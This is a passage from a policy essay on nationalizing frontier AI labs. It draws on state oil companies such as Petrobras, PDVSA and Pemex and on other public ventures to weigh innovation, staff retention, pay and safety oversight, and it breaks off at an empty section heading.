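Petrobras had little choice about where to look for oil. Brazil imported most of its oil when prices soared in 1973, and the company made its first commercial find in the Campos Basin, off Rio de Janeiro, a year later. It found the giant Albacora and Marlim fields there in 1984 and 1985, partly in water too deep for existing production technology. Assayag (1999) reports in *Petrobras Technology* that by the end of 1997 only 13 percent of Brazil's reserves were on land, and 73 percent were under more than 400 meters of water.

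In 1986 Petrobras started PROCAP, a six-year research program with 109 projects, to learn how to produce oil in up to 1,000 meters of water. Its engineers put the wellheads on the seabed, controlled them from the surface, and used floating platforms or ships instead of platforms that stood on the bottom. Flexible pipes carried the oil up to these vessels, which separated it from gas and water. A follow-up, PROCAP-2000, began in 1993 and aimed for 1,000 to 3,000 meters. A third, PROCAP-3000, began in 2000, according to Marine Technology News.

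| Year | Step | Water depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | First production in the Campos Basin, at Enchova | 120 m |
| 1990 | Claimed world depth record for production, at Marlim | 721 m |
| 1994 | Another Marlim well begins producing | 1,027 m |
| 1997 | Production ship moored at South Marlim | 1,420 m |
| 2006 | Discovery of Tupi | 2,126 m |

The 1997 ship was the first floating production unit moored entirely with polyester ropes. Steel lines become so heavy in deep water that they pull the vessel down, and polyester is much lighter. Petrobras also used small pilot systems before it built full-sized ones. From the pilots, engineers learned, for example, that wax and ice-like solids could block the pipes on the cold seabed, and they could solve the problem before it threatened an entire field. Income from each phase could help pay for the next.

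Some of this happened in the same period as the wells in Thurber's data. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrobras Pushing Edge of Deepwater Frontier* (1991) reported that Petrobras had tested more than 60 wells in over 500 meters of water by 1985. That count may be too high, since *Deepwater activities offshore Brazil*, a Petrobras conference paper, says the company only started drilling in deep water in the mid-1980s. It reports 180 wells in 400 to 1,800 meters after ten years. On either count, a state company was doing frontier work when the theory predicted that private companies would do most of it.

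Tupi is the stronger example, because Petrobras had already lost its legal monopoly. The company and its partners acquired blocks in the Santos Basin after a bidding round in 2000. They surveyed 20,000 square kilometers with 3D seismic imaging, according to *Brazilian Pre-Salt Province*, and found signs of oil beneath a layer of salt up to 2,000 meters thick. The first well took more than a year and cost $240 million according to Hart Energy, or $270 million according to Offshore's *Tupi extended well test sheds light on Brazil’s subsalt bonanza*. Later wells each took 60 days and cost about $60 million. For a time, Petrobras was the only operator in Brazil that had drilled deep enough to test the rock under the salt.

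*New strategies on horizon for exploration companies*, in the Oil & Gas Journal, lists Brazil's pre-salt among several new regions where private international companies lagged behind. Today both private and national companies work at the frontier. Wood Mackenzie said in 2026 that seven major oil companies (a group that usually includes Equinor) and some national oil companies, including Petrobras, Malaysia's Petronas and Turkey's TPAO, had the skills and appetite for risk to work in more than 1,500 meters of water.

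Thurber and Hults explain Petrobras in a way that is compatible with Nolan and Thurber's argument. A government that depends heavily on oil revenue can't afford many dry wells, so Angola's Sonangol left the risk to foreign companies. A government with less need for quick revenue can let its company take intelligent risks and build technical skill. Brazil needed the oil more than the income from selling it. The United States is closer to Brazil than to Angola, since the federal budget doesn't depend on profits from AI.

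But Petrobras had outside suppliers and partners, an advantage that a nationalized lab would lack. The 1991 Oil & Gas Journal report describes research with dozens of Brazilian and foreign organizations, wellhead equipment from an American firm's subsea division and a local manufacturer, and control systems from Britain's Ferranti. PROCAP-2000 added cooperation agreements with Shell, Agip, BP, and Statoil. At Tupi, the private companies BG and Galp held 35 percent of the block and shared the cost.

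Petrobras also had the advantage of time. It found Marlim in 1985 and needed nine years to produce oil there from more than 1,000 meters of water. The oil was still there in 1994, and no competitor was allowed to drill for it until 1997. A lab that took nine years to solve a problem would probably find that others had solved it long before. Petrobras is good evidence that a state company can do frontier engineering, even one that later became the center of a huge bribery scandal, but much weaker evidence that a state company can keep up with competitors.

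### Which oil findings carry over

A finding about state oil companies is useful for AI only if its cause would also be present at a lab. Some findings depend on rich oil fields or on rents, and others on what politicians and managers gain from state ownership.

| Finding on oil | Main cause | Carries over to an AI lab? |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC's state companies produce more from the same assets | Geology: better fields | No |
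| State companies produce less from the same reserves | Geology: unsold oil keeps, so governments can save it | No, because an unused model loses value |
| State companies raise more revenue for large exporters | Rents | No, while labs need outside money |
| Saudi kings protected Aramco's managers | Rents: its oil paid for almost everything else | Hardly, since a lab would supply little of the budget |
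| State companies employ more people | Incentives: politicians gain and taxpayers pay | Yes |
| Governments make the company sell cheaply | Incentives: voters like low prices | Yes, as cheap access to models |
| Statoil's managers told the board late about Mongstad's costs | Incentives: the owner relies on managers for information | Yes |
| Managers face little threat of takeover or bankruptcy | Incentives: the state won't sell or close the company | Yes, though Anthropic's founders are already hard to remove |
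| Nigeria's NNPC kept changing its chief | Incentives: new leaders want their own people | Yes |

Even when a finding about oil companies applies to AI labs, the effect may differ in size. A thousand unneeded jobs would cost a lab little compared with a training run, so politicians could do more for their supporters by choosing where the lab built its data centers and whose equipment it bought. Wolf's staffing estimates therefore give reason to expect political favors at a lab, but not to expect its payroll to grow as much as an oil company's.

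Another incentive also carries over from oil to AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that owning shares in a company gives a government an interest in its growth. If the proposed fund held Nvidia shares, its managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips at home and abroad, just as private investors do. The essay points out that Norway's wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies and doesn't seem to have made them greener. This incentive doesn't depend on geology, and it would apply even to a small stake without voting rights.

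### Weapons laboratories, NASA and Airbus

Critics of the oil comparison often prefer examples from high technology. Grogan expects governments to take authority over AI as they did over earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, so the American nuclear weapons laboratories are an obvious precedent. Los Alamos opened in April 1943, and its scientists tested a bomb 27 months later. The government owned the laboratory, but the University of California ran it.

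In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore's first two test devices fizzled in 1953, but it went on to design the warhead for the navy's Polaris missile. This shows that a state owner can keep some competition, which most oil states gave up when they created a single national company. But in 2014 an advisory panel set up by Congress judged the government's management of the weapons complex inefficient and ineffective, partly because officials spent so much effort checking compliance with detailed rules. The laboratories also had one customer and no commercial competitors, so they never had to win users from a cheaper product.

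In 2011 NASA used its own cost model to estimate what it would have spent to develop SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in its traditional way. The estimate was about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. The gap overstates the advantage of private ownership, because the model drew on the costs of earlier NASA projects and SpaceX benefited from decades of public research. NASA had also helped fund the rocket, paying SpaceX fixed amounts as it reached agreed milestones. The case suggests that a government can sometimes get frontier technology more cheaply as a demanding customer than as an owner.

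Airbus is closer to a lab in some ways, since it sells complex products in a world market and earns no resource rent. European governments launched it around 1970 to challenge the American aircraft industry. R Street concedes that Airbus succeeded but blames government ownership for the 2006 crisis over its A380 airliner, which was more than two years late and cost Airbus's parent company an initial $7 billion. The leaders of France and Germany then negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs, and Airbus's chief executive called the political interference "a poison."

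R Street firmly opposes state shareholdings, and its essay gets the name of the parent company, EADS, wrong. The delay happened because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of their design software, so the wiring they designed didn't fit. Political pressure to divide the work between countries made that kind of mistake more likely. But Boeing, which is privately owned, delivered its 787 more than three years late after spreading the work among suppliers around the world. The dispute over job cuts is better evidence against state ownership than the delay.

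None of these cases matches a frontier lab on every point. Warhead designs and airliners stay in use for decades, for example, so their makers can survive a slow period better than a lab could. Each case also involves only a few organizations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ownership from other factors. Oil has dozens of state companies in very different countries, private companies that do the same work, and many changes of ownership. It is a worse match for AI than Airbus is, but it provides far more evidence on how governments behave as owners.

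### Sovereign oil and "sovereign AI"

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) use oil history for a different purpose, to study companies that sell governments "sovereign AI," meaning chips, cloud services and models that are supposed to give a country control over its own AI. They compare Nvidia's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to 2025, and material from other technology companies, with how American and British oil companies operated in the Middle East before nationalization.

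Yew and colleagues found similar language at Aramco and Nvidia. Aramco, while it was still American-owned, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the modern nation. Nvidia also talks of partnership and promises countries leadership in AI. In both cases, they argue, the foreign company gains access to land and energy while keeping much of the control.

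The paper describes limits to its own analogy. Foreign oil companies came to a country to extract a resource that was already there, while AI companies come to sell a product. Oil exists only in certain places, but Nvidia's chief executive says every country can produce its own AI. The paper also deals mostly with the decades before nationalization, so it offers little evidence on how state oil companies performed afterwards. Its comparison applies better to a country buying American AI than to the United States taking over an American lab.

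Yew and colleagues' most relevant finding for nationalization is that Middle Eastern countries still depended on foreign experts after taking over their oil, partly because foreign companies had trained local staff to run particular machines while research and engineering stayed elsewhere. They see a similar risk when Nvidia trains developers on its own tools. They report that one of Nvidia's software licenses starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a government with 10,000 chips would pay at least $45 million a year, and it might find it hard to switch.

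They also quote a warning that countries unable to scrutinize a company's operations might have no more than "token authority" over it. James describes the same problem in oil joint ventures, where a state company can hold the majority and all the formal rights but lack the experience to use them. The commission in Bernie Sanders's bill could have the same problem unless it hired its own researchers.

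## Whether the experts would stay

Even a commission with its own researchers would need those inside the lab, who can quit. The best-known case of a state company losing its experts is Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), Venezuela's national oil company, which lost almost half its workforce in early 2003. Few of them resigned. President Hugo Chávez dismissed the rest after a strike, so the case mainly shows what can happen when a government and its company fight for control.

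### PDVSA before the strike

When Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in 1976, the local subsidiaries of Exxon and Shell became operating companies within PDVSA, and most of their Venezuelan staff stayed, as Aramco's staff did in Saudi Arabia. *Venezuela's PDVSA and World Energy Markets* (Mares and Altamirano, 2007) describes a company where people expected to spend their whole careers. A supervisor and a committee assessed each employee's work and potential, and anyone who met average standards effectively had a job for life.

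Two former PDVSA employees give a similar account in GEO ExPro's *Before the collapse in oil production, Venezuela saw another collapse*, under false names to protect relatives still in the country. One won a company scholarship as a student and spent six-week internships visiting rigs and studying rock cores. The other worked at Intevep, PDVSA's research center, and recalled that nobody there cared which politician a colleague favored.

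The company's structure also protected its staff. Until 1998 the three main operating companies competed with one another and hid information from head office. This was wasteful, since all three negotiated separately with the same turbine maker, but it meant that a president who put allies on PDVSA's board had little idea what was happening in the oil fields. In January 1998 the executives began merging the three companies to cut costs and planned to shed 7,000 jobs. Mares and Altamirano point out that the merger removed the executives' own protection a year before Chávez took office.

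Chávez had attacked PDVSA throughout his campaign as "a state inside the state" that did nothing for the poor. In 1999 he signed a law that made its employees public employees. Former executives complained that the company had gone through five boards and six presidents within a few years (Fletcher, 2003, *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez*). In April 2002 Chávez fired managers on live television, blowing a whistle as he named them. Employees protested in the streets, other opponents joined them, and a coup removed him for two days. He returned and promised to work with the executives.

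### The strike and the dismissals

The truce lasted until December 2, 2002, when PDVSA's managers and many of its staff joined a general strike meant to force Chávez from power. About half of the government's revenue came from oil, and the managers expected him to give in once the oil stopped. According to Mares and Altamirano, output fell from 3.3 million barrels a day in November to 700,000 in January. Chávez kept the army's loyalty and waited. After an ultimatum expired in mid-January, the company treated anyone still on strike as having abandoned their job.

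In the government's defense, Chávez had won an election after promising to bring PDVSA under control, and the law let him choose its board. Managers of a state-owned company then shut off most of the country's exports to force him out. RANE's *venezuela producing oil amid political unrest* (2014) describes the episode as company leaders locking out their workers for more than 50 days. Javier Alvarado, a manager who had stayed on the job, asked in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA's credibility push bumps up against lingering concerns over more political unrest* (2003), "How can an executive go on strike?" He said Exxon or Shell would have fired anyone who tried it.

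Managers who stayed also thought the old PDVSA was overstaffed. They cited a pre-Chávez study that reportedly found 12,000 surplus staff. At the Paraguaná refineries, which lost half their employees, managers said operating costs had fallen from $1.90 to $1.47 a barrel.

The dismissed staff saw themselves as defending a professional company from a political takeover. Chávez lent their account some support in January 2004, when he told the National Assembly that he had provoked the crisis on purpose. Whoever started it, he could have removed the strike's leaders and kept most of the engineers. Instead he fired both groups and barred them from working for any firm that did business with PDVSA.

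Reports of how many people lost their jobs differ mainly because of their dates. Some 800 had lost their jobs by January 10, 2003, and as many as 12,000 by mid-February, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. The usual final figure is a little over 18,000, from a workforce of about 40,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Oil Workers Moving On* gives 20,000, which looks like rounding. Mares and Altamirano also give 11,000, but that is the net fall in staff during 2003, after the company rehired or replaced some people.

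| Group | Share lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 75% | Los Angeles Times |
| Research scientists | 70% | Los Angeles Times |
| Refinery employees | 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| Executives | 67% | Mares and Altamirano |
| Middle managers | 67% | Mares and Altamirano |
| Professionals | 56% | Mares and Altamirano |
| Executives, western division | 97% | Oil & Gas Journal |
| Technical professionals, western division | 73% | Oil & Gas Journal |
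| Unionized workers, western division | 36% | Oil & Gas Journal |

These percentages cover different job categories and parts of the company, so they don't have to match. "Professionals", for instance, probably includes accountants and lawyers as well as engineers. But they all show that PDVSA kept most of its manual workers and lost most of the people who directed their work. The western division's figures came from PDVSA itself, which had no reason to exaggerate its losses.

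### How much of the decline the dismissals explain

Venezuela produced 3.1 million barrels a day in 2005 and 0.9 million in 2024, according to API's *Venezuela’s oil production has fallen by 70% over the past two decades*. Output at first recovered quickly after the events of 2003, and most of the collapse came more than ten years later, though many people blame all of it on those events.

By late 2003 PDVSA claimed to be producing 3.1 million barrels a day, while its opponents said 2.6 million. Part of the gap arose because PDVSA counted some 360,000 barrels of extra-heavy oil and gas liquids that OPEC's figure left out. Even on the lower estimate, some of the shortfall came from damaged wells rather than changes in staff. Sand had filled many wells when the pressure dropped during the strike. Larry Goldstein, an American oil analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor that 400,000 barrels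 a day were permanently lost. That was an early guess, but if it was right, damage to the wells explains more than half of the fall from 3.3 million to 2.6 million.

The loss of staff probably hurt more in the following decade, when oil prices soared and PDVSA failed to expand. *A tale of oil production collapse* (Aray Casanova and Vera, 2024) uses a weighted mix of other oil producers, a "synthetic Venezuela", to estimate what the country would have produced without Chávez. Venezuela produced about 1 million barrels a day less than this estimate on average from 1999 to 2021, and the gap widened markedly from the late 2000s. Lost expertise could plausibly take five years or more to affect output, because geologists and planners work on fields that will produce years later.

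Underinvestment could also plausibly take that long to show its effects. Hernández and Monaldi (2016), in *Weathering Collapse*, report that the government was taking so much cash out of PDVSA that the company passed up highly profitable projects. They list this alongside the dismissals, nationalizations and price controls, and don't try to measure the effect of each. They also note that output fell much faster in the fields PDVSA ran alone than in its joint ventures. A shortage of engineers at PDVSA could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of money, since the foreign partners brought both people and money.

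The oil price fell by more than half starting in mid-2014. Venezuela had 221 active drilling rigs that year and 3 a decade later. Oil output fell in both Venezuela and neighboring Colombia in 2016, but Colombia's stabilized in 2017 as prices recovered, while Venezuela's kept falling.

In August 2017 the United States barred new lending to PDVSA. The monthly decline in output then rose from 1.0 percent to 3.1 percent, or from 11 percent a year to 31 percent. Rodríguez (2022), in *Sanctions and Oil Production*, compared ventures in the Orinoco heavy-oil region that had been able to borrow abroad with others that had not. He estimates that sanctions caused about half of the later drop in output at the ventures with access to credit. Those ventures had been growing faster before the sanctions, which makes the comparison less reliable. His critics reply that PDVSA had already lost the markets'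 trust by 2017, and blame military managers and power cuts instead. A ban on oil sales to the United States followed in January 2019. By the end of that year output was between 650,000 and 700,000 barrels a day, about half the level of a year before, according to PE Media Network's *Venezuela feels the heat*.

So the dismissals are a good explanation for why the company couldn't grow during a boom, but a poor one for how fast it collapsed after 2014. Production has also recovered recently without the return of the engineers dismissed in 2003. Venezuela produced 924,000 barrels a day in January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Output reached 1.224 million by October, according to La Verdad's *La producción petrolera nacional mantiene el crecimiento y sube un 1,49 %* (2026), and in November the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, announced 1.269 million, according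 to De La Cruz's *Venezuela reaches oil production of 1.269 million barrels per day* (2026). It rose as sanctions eased and foreign companies returned with money and their own staff.

PDVSA will have a smaller part in any further recovery. In July 2026 the interim government published 29 pages of regulations that open everything from drilling to filling stations to private companies and don't mention PDVSA. World Oil's *Venezuela issues sweeping oil regulations to expand private sector role* (2026) describes the regulations as effectively ending PDVSA's control of the industry.

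### Where the dismissed staff went

The blacklist covered most of Venezuela's oil industry, so the dismissed staff had to change careers or leave the country. Lino Carrillo, who had managed one of PDVSA's largest refineries, looked for work in Caracas for two years and used up his savings. He then moved to northern Alberta to work on Suncor's oil sands. Three years after the strike, the Los Angeles Times estimated that about 1,000 of the dismissed staff had gone abroad. By 2014 thousands had, according to The Economist's *Venezuela’s loss of thousands of oil workers has been other countries’ gain* (2014).

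Alberta's oil sands resemble the heavy oil of the Orinoco, and PDVSA's specialists were among the few people who knew how to process it. Pedro Pereira, who had led PDVSA's research on processing heavy oil, built a new team at the University of Calgary. About three dozen Venezuelans joined it over time, two-thirds of them because of the dismissals, and all went on to jobs in Canada's oil industry. The number of Venezuelans in Alberta, across all occupations, rose from 465 in 2001 to 3,860 in 2011.

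Colombia gained the most. Its oil output had fallen to 526,000 barrels a day by 2005, and by 2014 it was about 1 million. A former PDVSA executive and his partners bought the company that ran the Rubiales field, which then produced barely 14,000 barrels a day, and made the field Colombia's largest. High prices, new oil laws and better security in former guerrilla areas also helped, so the Venezuelans can't take credit for the whole increase. Still, Rubiales shows that their expertise was valuable and could move to a neighboring country within a few years, without that country paying to train anyone.

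Few Venezuelan emigrants seem likely to return. *Amid Economic Crisis and Political Turmoil, Venezuelans Form a New Exodus* (Páez, 2017) draws on surveys and interviews with nearly 4,000 Venezuelans abroad, from all professions. Almost all wanted to help rebuild the country, but very few wanted to move back.

### What leaves with a team

The former PDVSA executive Luis Pacheco told the Los Angeles Times, "They've lost the clinical histories, the surgeons aren't there anymore." Technical skill carries over from one company to another, so PDVSA could replace some of it by hiring. The history of a particular oil well or refinery is harder to replace, because much of it exists only in the memory of people who worked there.

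The strikers at Venezuela's refineries expected to be back within weeks, so they didn't prepare the equipment for a long shutdown. Those who restarted it months later found hardened asphalt in the tanks and a sulfur unit that nobody had flushed properly. An experienced engineer from Texas would have known how to run a sulfur unit, but not what condition the strikers had left this one in.

Knowledge of who does what also disappears. PDVSA's finance office lost 87 percent of its staff and its planning office 80 percent. Bernard Mommer, an executive at the new PDVSA who had little reason to disparage it, told Altamirano that by 2006 the company could no longer put together an executive presentation, and that even getting a statistical chart was difficult. Drawing a chart is easy, but someone has to know which department holds the numbers, whether they are reliable, and whom to ask when two sets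 disagree.

PDVSA tried to rebuild by pairing new engineering graduates with retirees. One retiree told Oil & Gas Journal that he was working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and expected to continue for another year or two. Intevep lent several hundred of its remaining specialists to the oil fields and refineries, and put most of its research on hold.

Replacing lost engineers is slow because the few who remain have to train the newcomers. Suppose a department of 100 engineers loses 73, about the share that PDVSA's western division lost, and each of the remaining 27 can train one newcomer at a time over two years. The department then has 54 trained engineers after two years and is back to full strength after four, if everyone stays and the veterans can teach while doing the work of the missing 73. But people kept leaving PDVSA, and by 2014 Pereira was seeing a second wave of emigrants,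 young professionals with five or six years' experience. The average oil professional earned $50,000 a year in Venezuela and about $100,000 in Colombia.

Hiring more staff did not make up for the loss of experts. Páez reports that the number of oil workers had grown three- or fourfold since 1998 while output fell by about 1 million barrels a day. Many of the new employees may have done little oil work, since Chávez also used PDVSA to run social programs.

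A frontier lab's record of experiments is its equivalent of the clinical histories. The code, model weights and logs would stay with a new owner, but researchers who left would take their memory of what had failed and why, their sense of when a training run is going wrong, and their ideas about what to try next.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, an American AI start-up. It also paid about $650 million, largely for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its model, but in November its new chief executive said it had stopped trying to build the next generation of frontier models. The departures may not be the only reason, since Inflection had struggled to find a business before the deal. But owning a competitive model didn't enable the remaining company to make another one.

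### Lab pay and the civil service

Venezuela lost young engineers to a country that paid twice as much. The pay gap between frontier labs and the US government is far wider. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, tops out at just under $200,000 a year, and special approval can raise the pay for a critical post to about $250,000. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported. That year Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher a package worth about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times.

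Schneier and Sanders want a nationalized lab to pay its researchers at civil service rates, and say that anyone dissatisfied can go elsewhere, if the remaining private labs can still afford to pay much more. But their plan applies only after investors have given up on the labs, when jobs elsewhere might be scarce and badly paid.

But even a severe crash would leave a gap between private and civil-service pay. If stock awards fell by 80 percent, an average OpenAI employee would still receive $300,000 a year in shares on top of a salary. Google and Meta fund much of their AI research from advertising, so they could keep hiring when OpenAI could not. There has been no crash so far, and a typical researcher who moved to civil-service pay now would give up more than four-fifths of their income while several competitors were recruiting.

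The rule wouldn't save much either. Cutting the pay of 2,000 researchers from $1.7 million to $200,000 each would save $3 billion a year, less than 4 percent of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Schneier and Sanders have a stronger argument about fairness, since taxpayers earning $60,000 might reasonably object to paying anyone millions. A government that shared this concern could still copy the national laboratories, where contractors set pay outside the civil-service scale.

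Bernie Sanders's bill would still let labs pay staff in stock, but they would owe the public fund matching shares, which would roughly double the cost to the other shareholders.

### How easily researchers move

In November 2023 OpenAI came close to losing a larger share of its staff than PDVSA did. The board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on a Friday. By the middle of the next week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The board gave in, and Altman was back within five days.

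PDVSA's strikers stopped most of Venezuela's oil exports for two months and lost. OpenAI's staff won without missing a day's work because they could leave for another employer. California law voids nearly all noncompete agreements, and a researcher can often change employers without moving house. Congress could try to restrict such moves for a nationalized lab, for example by treating what its researchers know as a state secret. That might slow departures, but it would also discourage people from joining.

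In the hiring contests of 2025, high pay drew some AI researchers to new labs but failed to attract or keep others. Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta recruited a group of OpenAI's researchers that summer and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new lab. A few of Meta's recruits left within weeks, some to return to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that he had refused to raise individual salaries to match its offers.

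There is little evidence on how long government AI bodies keep their staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a lab, and it attracted senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The US government's Tech Force program, announced in December 2025, offers technologists salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000 for two-year terms. That may be a realistic way to bring in experts temporarily, but PDVSA's trainees were only becoming useful after about two years, when such a term would end.

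Politics can drive staff out of a government office faster than low pay does. In February 2025, a month after the change of administration, people who had accepted federal salaries left their jobs. They included the first director of the US AI Safety Institute and 21 employees of the former US Digital Service, which repairs government software. The 21 resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to dismantle public services.

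### Mission as a substitute for pay

Supporters of public labs could answer that researchers care about more than money. Schneier and Sanders describe nationalization as a chance for staff to return to developing AI safely in the public interest, "if they are serious about it." OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, told Wired that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value to join. But OpenAI still paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

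Retention figures also give the argument some support. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, and Meta could afford to match its pay. But Anthropic's employees also held shares that were rising fast, so it is hard to tell how many stayed because of the mission.

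Many of Anthropic's employees are now rich on paper, and once they can sell their shares, a lower salary would matter less to them. Some might accept a government salary because they no longer need the money. Others might retire or start their own companies.

A bigger difficulty is that people who work for a mission want a say in what it is. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling advanced AI, resigned over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. PDVSA's staff also had a strong sense of mission. One of the women who spoke to GEO ExPro had wanted to work in oil since school, and she joined the strike despite worrying about what it would do to the company. A public lab might therefore keep idealistic researchers on modest pay under one president and lose them under the next. If the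 new administration wanted them to work on weapons, for example, higher pay might not keep them.

### AI agents as replacements

AI labs increasingly have machines that can do an engineer's job, which PDVSA's managers did not. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

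Agents could help most with the knowledge that PDVSA found hardest to replace. An agent that can search every experiment log and internal message would find the right numbers for Mommer's chart in minutes. Agents also don't resign when the government changes, and they leave written records of their own work, so a growing part of a lab's experience stays in its files.

AI agents can't yet replace the team. OpenAI's figure covers tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean agents do 46 percent of the research. Someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an agent has failed. The median researcher at OpenAI also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, three times the highest ordinary federal salary. A government that cut pay and relied on agents would still have to pay for a lot of computing.

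Competitors would have agents as well. If a nationalized lab lost 700 of its 1,000 researchers, agents might let the remaining 300 make up for the loss by each doing more than three times as much work. But a competitor that kept all 1,000 of its own researchers and had equally good agents would presumably speed up too, and the nationalized lab would fall behind even if it produced more than before.

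The timing of a takeover could therefore decide how much the departures matter. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, a government that nationalized a lab after that date might lose most of the staff and still keep most of the lab's research ability, provided it had the computers. In a 2027 takeover, the researchers would probably still be the scarcest thing the government acquired.

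### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic's employees may provide the first useful data. Companies usually bar staff from selling shares for up to six months after going public, which for Anthropic would mean until about May 2027. If few employees leave once they can sell, pay is probably not what keeps them, and a nationalized lab's lower salaries would matter less. This wouldn't show how they would react to a new owner. The best available evidence on that would be departure rates at the British and American government institutes before and after a change of government, compared with rates at the labs over the same months.

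A lab could also test how much knowledge leaves with a team. It could give capable outsiders the code, logs and agents behind last year's model, and the same amount of computing power, then ask them to build an equivalent without talking to anyone who had worked on it. If they needed about as long as the original team, most of the lab's knowledge would be in its files, and a government could keep the lab running if its staff left. If they needed an extra year, competitors would be well ahead by the time they finished.

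## Whether state ownership would make the labs safer

Some supporters of nationalization would accept a slower lab if it were safer. A public lab could spend extra months testing a model because it wouldn't need to make a profit, whereas a private lab that does this loses customers to its competitors. But a government that owns a dangerous business has to police it, and every fault its inspectors find costs it money and embarrasses it. In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible. By their reasoning, people who want strict rules for AI should want the labs to stay private.

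### The explosion at Amuay

Shortly after 1 a.m. on August 25, 2012, a gas cloud exploded at Amuay, a PDVSA refinery in western Venezuela. FABIG's *Amuay Refinery, Falcón, Venezuela, 01 September 2012*, an account by an engineering group that studies fires and explosions, traces the gas to a failed pump seal near some storage tanks. Workers found the cloud during a routine inspection but couldn't stop the leak. The gas drifted for about an hour and then ignited, probably when someone started a car to get away. The explosion killed 48 people, most of them National Guard soldiers posted at the site. It also injured 151 and damaged more than 1,600 homes.

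PDVSA had plenty of warning that the site was in poor condition. Time reported that, according to company files, maintenance planned at Amuay for 2011 was never completed. In March 2012 engineers working for the insurer QBE counted 222 accidents during 2011 at the refining complex that includes Amuay. About 100 involved fires, according to Fox News (2014), and 60 were breaks or leaks in pipes carrying flammable liquids.

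A former manager said the complex used to have fewer than five accidents a year. He had lost his job in the 2003 dismissals and probably didn't count the small fires and leaks that QBE's engineers included, so accidents may have risen much less than fortyfold, but the complex was still having 100 fires a year, or about two a week.

The government replied that it had spent $6 billion on refinery maintenance in five years, or $1.2 billion a year. In 2011 alone, PDVSA gave $10.4 billion to President Chávez's social programs. The company could therefore have spent more on maintenance, though these figures don't show how much the refineries needed.

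A year after the explosion, the government published a 117-page report that blamed sabotage and found that someone had deliberately loosened bolts on a pump, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What was behind Venezuela's deadly oil refinery explosion?*. Critics replied that they had heard claims of sabotage before, and a union leader blamed poor maintenance for PDVSA's accidents in general. Rafael Ramírez, who presented the report, was president of PDVSA and oil minister, so he was judging a company he ran. He may have been right about the bolts, but some workers said the site's emergency plans had failed during the hour before the explosion, and sabotage wouldn't excuse that.

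QBE's engineers had less reason than the ministry to play down the problems, because their client would have to pay for an accident. But the public learned of their report only after the explosion.

### Pemex's record to 2026

*Pemex en la mira 2T2026* (2026), a report by the Mexican think tank IMCO, collects Pemex's published accident rates for the first half of every year since 2011. From January to June 2026 Pemex had 0.42 accidents per million hours worked, up from 0.29 a year earlier. Its severity index, based on working days lost to injuries, rose from 14 to 26, the third-highest level in the series.

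The rates vary a lot from year to year. In October 2025 Pemex (2025) announced that accidents had become 17 percent less frequent and 44 percent less severe, and credited its preventive management. Frequency averaged 0.39 over the sixteen half-years, so neither the improvement in 2025 nor the increase in 2026 shows a lasting change.

The rates may also miss some of the victims. In March 2026 heavy rain washed oily water out of the new Olmeca refinery, and the water caught fire outside the perimeter wall. According to Pemex (2026), five people died, but only one of them worked for the company. A measure based on employees' working hours may leave out the other four.

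More accidents followed. A worker died in May after an explosion at the Salina Cruz refinery, and a second explosion there burned three workers at the end of June, according to Reuters' *Explosion at Pemex refinery in Salina Cruz leaves three workers injured* (2026). Diario de Yucatán's *Cuatro trabajadores lesionados por incendio en ducto de Pemex en Tototlán* (2026) reports that a fire injured four people cleaning a fuel pipeline in November, and its *Explosión en instalaciones de Pemex en Cadereyta moviliza a Protección Civil* (2026) describes another explosion three weeks later.

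Pemex also owns a refinery at Deer Park, Texas, where toxic gas killed two contract workers in October 2024. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) investigated and published its final report in February. The board can't fine anyone, but Pemex is an ordinary foreign company in Texas, so the board doesn't answer to Pemex or to its owner, the Mexican government.

### Deepwater Horizon and Snorre A

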